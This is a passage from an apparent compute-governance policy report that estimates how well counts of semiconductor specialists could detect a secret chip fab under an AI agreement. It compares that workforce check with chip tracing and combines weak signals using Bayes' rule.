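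The standard deviations treat each low and high value as the ends of a 90 percent range, which on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. For the specialist share, that gives (30 − 8)/3.29, or 6.7 percentage points, and 6.7 percent of 195,000 people is about 13,000. For entrants it gives 1,110 a year, or about 5,500 over five years, because the checker would repeat the same assumptions every year. The combined error is

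σ(U) = √(13,000² + 5,500² + 3,800² + 2,200² + 2,100²) ≈ 15,000

and the threshold is 3.29 times that, or about 49,000. A bell curve fits such wide ranges badly, so the result is only a rough indication of size.

Even a perfect census of the manufacturing workforce would reduce the combined error only from 15,000 to about 14,500. Halving the error in the specialist share would reduce it to about 9,900. That share is the product of three proportions, two of which are guesses. The numbers of leavers and verified jobs are also guesses.

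The number of entrants is also based on guessed proportions, and its range may be too narrow. Simon cites 51job's figure of 67,000 people recruited from campuses in 2021, more than twice the 28,900 graduates in related subjects who joined the industry in 2020. If the difference is made up of graduates in other subjects, and they become specialists at the same rate, there would be about 5,800 new specialists a year, well above the high value.

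Some of the error in the specialist share could cancel if the checker takes the share from the declared fabs and applies it to the whole country. If four fifths of specialists work in those fabs, an error in the share affects only the remaining fifth. The combined error then falls to about 7,800 and the threshold to about 26,000, but the state would be supplying the share, which is the most important input.

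### Individual records, then inspections

With individual records, the checker can list people instead of multiplying a workforce by a share. The checker can also see from the records when someone completes five years in a fab, and no longer has to estimate entrants from graduate statistics. Four sources of error remain. The ranges below are all assumptions for a pool of 34,500 people, of whom 27,600 work in declared fabs and 6,900 elsewhere.

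| Source of error (low / middle / high) | Records | Standard deviation | Records, inspections and roster | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists outside declared fabs | 5,900 / 6,900 / 7,900 | 610 | 6,600 / 6,900 / 7,200 | 180 |
| Innocent absences | 500 / 900 / 1,300 | 240 | 100 / 250 / 400 | 90 |
| False or outdated entries at declared fabs | 0 / 400 / 800 | 240 | 0 / 140 / 275 | 80 |
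| Specialists missing from the registers | 0 / 350 / 700 | 210 | 0 / 170 / 340 | 100 |
| Combined | | 730 | | 240 |

The largest error comes from specialists outside declared fabs, because insurance records don't give a person's speciality. It accounts for about 70 percent of the variance with records alone and more than half after inspections. Interviews at equipment makers and universities would reduce this error. The figure of 275 false entries comes from sampling. If inspectors drew 300 names from the 27,600 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 275 entries were false.

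Even the best of these balances has a detection threshold of about 800 people, nearly seven times the minimum crew of 123 specialists who could make 100,000 H100e a year. To detect one such crew, the checker would need to cut the balance's standard deviation to about 37 people, or 0.1 percent of the pool. That is half the relative error the IAEA expects at a uranium enrichment plant, where inspectors weigh containers of a single substance.

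The roster of veterans has a smaller error because it covers so few people. Checking a roster of 450 names against 50 names from foreign equipment makers would give an estimate of about 480 veterans, with a standard deviation of about 17. With 200 names from equipment makers, the standard deviation would fall to about 9, and the alarm threshold would be 28 missing veterans, provided inspectors had located all the others. A state that needed 30 veterans for a secret fab would probably trigger an alarm. If it needed only ten, the chance of an alarm would be about one in three.

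### From missing people to hidden chips

At the middle ratio of 8 specialists per 1,000 wafers a month, each specialist corresponds to 125 wafers a month. At 9.6 H100e per wafer, that is

12 × 125 × 9.6 = 14,400 H100e a year

for every person the checker fails to place.

| | Public data | Records | Records, inspections and roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold (specialists) | 49,000 | 2,400 | 800 |
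| Threshold in minimum crews | about 410 | 20 | 7 |
| Wafers a month | 6.1 million | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| H100e a year | 700 million | 35 million | 12 million |
| Chance of an alarm if 120 specialists are hidden | 5% | 7% | 12% |

The public-data result is more than three times the world's stock of AI compute at the start of 2029 in the Plan A scenario, which is absurd as a forecast. It means only that public workforce data set no useful limit, and that a state would run short of equipment, money and electricity long before it ran out of engineers.

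The third column is not much more useful, because a hidden fab starting 100,000 wafers a month would exceed all the advanced capacity SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2026. If the checker's count came out exactly as expected, the upper limit on hidden specialists would be half the threshold, or about 400 people, who could still run 50,000 wafers a month and make almost 6 million H100e a year.

Converting the number of specialists into H100e adds uncertainty. With a staffing ratio of 16 and 4.8 H100e per wafer, 800 specialists could make 2.9 million H100e a year. With a ratio of 4 and 15.6 H100e per wafer, they could make 37 million. The staffing ratio contributes slightly more to this spread than the output per wafer. Yields could also change from month to month. American Affairs describes SMIC as pushing its lithography machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent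 yields. But even the lower estimate is 29 times the 100,000 H100e that might matter under a strict agreement.

### How a state could use the margin

A state knows how many specialists it has hidden, but the checker doesn't. If the checker's count happens to be 200 too low one year, the state could hide another 200 people without getting closer to the alarm level.

A state could pad a declared fab's payroll at little cost in wages. Cao reports that core chip jobs paid an average of $2,566 a month in the first nine months of 2022. At that rate, keeping 120 absent engineers on the payroll would cost about $3.7 million a year. The lost production could cost far more, because at the middle ratio those engineers could support 15,000 wafers a month in a large fab. That is about 17 times the 870 wafers a month that a secret fab would need to start to produce 100,000 H100e a year. Chinese foundries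 may also have few engineers to spare. Tom's Hardware reports that an executive at Chongqing Xinlian, a state-owned foundry, named talent retention as a key constraint on expansion. Gate records and machine log-ins at the declared fab would show fewer people than the payroll.

The state could train extra specialists at the declared fabs instead of removing existing staff. Hiring 185 graduates to end up with 120 specialists would cost up to $5.7 million a year in wages, but spending more wouldn't shorten the years of experience they would need. The extra hiring would be most conspicuous in a slump. In 2023, according to Digitimes, Chinese chip companies laid off staff and sharply cut openings for inexperienced people, so a fab that doubled its graduate hiring that year would have needed a good explanation. The trainees' later resignations would also leave a trace, particularly if many from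 the same intake left within a few months.

A state could also staff a secret fab without recruiting anyone, by making its existing specialists work longer hours. If 480 specialists work 40 hours a week, 320 could cover the same hours by working 60, which would free 160 for the secret fab. The longer hours would cause fatigue, mistakes and perhaps resignations, and the state would gain little if the specialists already worked 60 hours. Unpaid overtime would not appear in insurance or tax records, but inspectors could detect it from gate times and machine log-ins, which would show fewer people working longer days. The state would also have to explain where the 160 had gone, or keep them on the payroll as padding.

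If 1 percent of China's specialists retire each year, about 1,450 would retire in five years, and a crew of 120 would need only one in twelve of them. Retirees would be cheap to hire because they already have pensions, but some of their knowledge would be out of date, and many might refuse night shifts. A checker who still counted retirees in the pool would notice that they were working again only if inspectors visited them at home or tax records showed a second income.

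Hiring engineers from display and solar plants would not change the workforce balance, since the pool of chip engineers never included them. Retraining 120 of them for two years would cost about $7.4 million in wages, and their first wafers would probably have poor yields. Inspectors might notice a group of trainees from the display industry in a declared fab, especially if they left together once they could work unsupervised. Digitimes describes chip engineers moving from Xi'an, Chengdu and Wuhan to Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, so a group moving to an inland city with no declared fab would also stand out.

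A state could combine these methods by taking perhaps 30 people from each of four sources, which would leave a weaker trace at each. But more managers would then have to know about the project or accept an odd request without asking why.

### Counting the chips instead

Koopmanschap and Barten attempted a similar balance for the chips themselves in July 2026, using figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some known but small and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

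The figure of one million chips is a judgement about what further tracing would achieve, not a calculated threshold with a false-alarm rate. Some of those chips are much faster than an H100, so together they could amount to more than a million H100e. The limit is still much tighter than that of the workforce balance, which could miss 12 million H100e of production in a single year even with inspectors and full records.

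The count of people has a smaller relative error than the count of chips. An error of 800 specialists is 2.3 percent of 34,500, whereas an error of a million chips is 5 percent of 20.2 million. The workforce balance loses this advantage when people are converted into chip output, because an error of one engineer becomes an error of 14,400 H100e a year.

But the two balances cover different violations. The total of 20.2 million includes only chips from known makers, so a checker could trace every one and still miss a secret fab. A fab making 100,000 H100e a year would take ten years to produce as many chips as may already be unaccounted for, counting each as one H100e. Finding existing chips is therefore more urgent at the start of an agreement, but secret production matters more the longer the agreement lasts.

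Koopmanschap and Barten also expect hidden data centres to become undetectable before hidden fabs do, because a fab would be larger than the data centres it supplied. That argument is reasonable for buildings and machines but doesn't apply to staff, since a crew of 120 is too small for any of the three balances to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which would address the secret fab more directly than counting workers.

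### Joining a weak signal to other evidence

A signal too weak to prove anything can still change how likely a secret fab seems. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is a secret fab / chance if there isn't)

Suppose a checker initially puts the chance that a state has a secret fab with 120 specialists at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. With records and inspections, the chance of a workforce alarm is 12 percent if the fab exists and 5 percent if it doesn't. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds by 2.4 and raises the probability to about 11 percent. An alarm from public data would leave the probability at 5 percent.

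The table adds two other kinds of evidence, purchases and imagery. Baker suggests watching fabs' procurement for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials, and a checker could watch machine sales in the same way. The percentages for both kinds of evidence are invented.

| Evidence, added in order | Chance with a secret fab | Chance without one | Odds multiply by | Probability of a secret fab |
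|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | | | | 5% |
| Workforce alarm | 12% | 5% | 2.4 | 11% |
| Unexplained machine purchases | 40% | 4% | 10 | 56% |
| Suspicious building in satellite images | 30% | 10% | 3 | 79% |

Without the workforce alarm, the other two would have raised the probability to 61 percent. The workforce count therefore adds some evidence, but less than either of the others, and it is the only one that requires access to millions of personal records.

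If the workforce balance raises no alarm, the probability of a secret fab falls only from 5 percent to 4.6 percent, because the check would miss the fab's crew 88 percent of the time. The roster of veterans is a much better signal. If a secret fab needed 30 veterans, and the chance of an alarm was about 95 percent with the fab and 5 percent without it, an alarm from the roster alone would raise the probability from 5 percent to 50 percent.

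Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent, but an innocent event can set off several alarms at once. A company building a plant for power chips would hire process engineers, buy deposition machines and put up a cleanroom. Suppose 10 percent of innocent cases with unexplained machine purchases also produce a workforce alarm, instead of 5 percent. The workforce alarm then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the two signals together give a probability of 39 percent instead of 56.

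Machine purchases will also become weaker evidence if China learns to make all its own tools. The EUV prototype in Shenzhen is a step toward that, although OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* describes it as filling nearly an entire factory floor. If the chance that a secret fab leaves suspicious purchases fell from 40 to 10 percent, a workforce alarm and a purchase alarm together would put the probability of a secret fab at only 24 percent. Workforce evidence would then matter more relative to purchase evidence, even though it would be no stronger than before.

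Most alarms would be false. In 1,000 yearly balances, 50 of them for states with a secret fab, the checker could expect 6 true alarms and about 48 false ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would cut the false alarms to about 10, but also cut the true ones to fewer than 2.

Each false alarm takes inspectors' time and exposes some of an honest company's staff and processes to outsiders. Repeated alarms could also lead governments to ignore the next one, or give a state that wants to leave the agreement an excuse. How probable a secret fab must be to justify these risks depends on the response. If overlooking a secret fab does ten times as much harm as a needless inspection, an inspection that would reliably settle the question is worthwhile once the probability of a secret fab exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. A workforce alarm at 11 percent would narrowly justify an inspection,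 if the checker had a site to inspect. If a wrong accusation does as much harm as overlooking a fab, the checker should not make one below 50 percent, and would first need evidence from the purchases or something equally strong.
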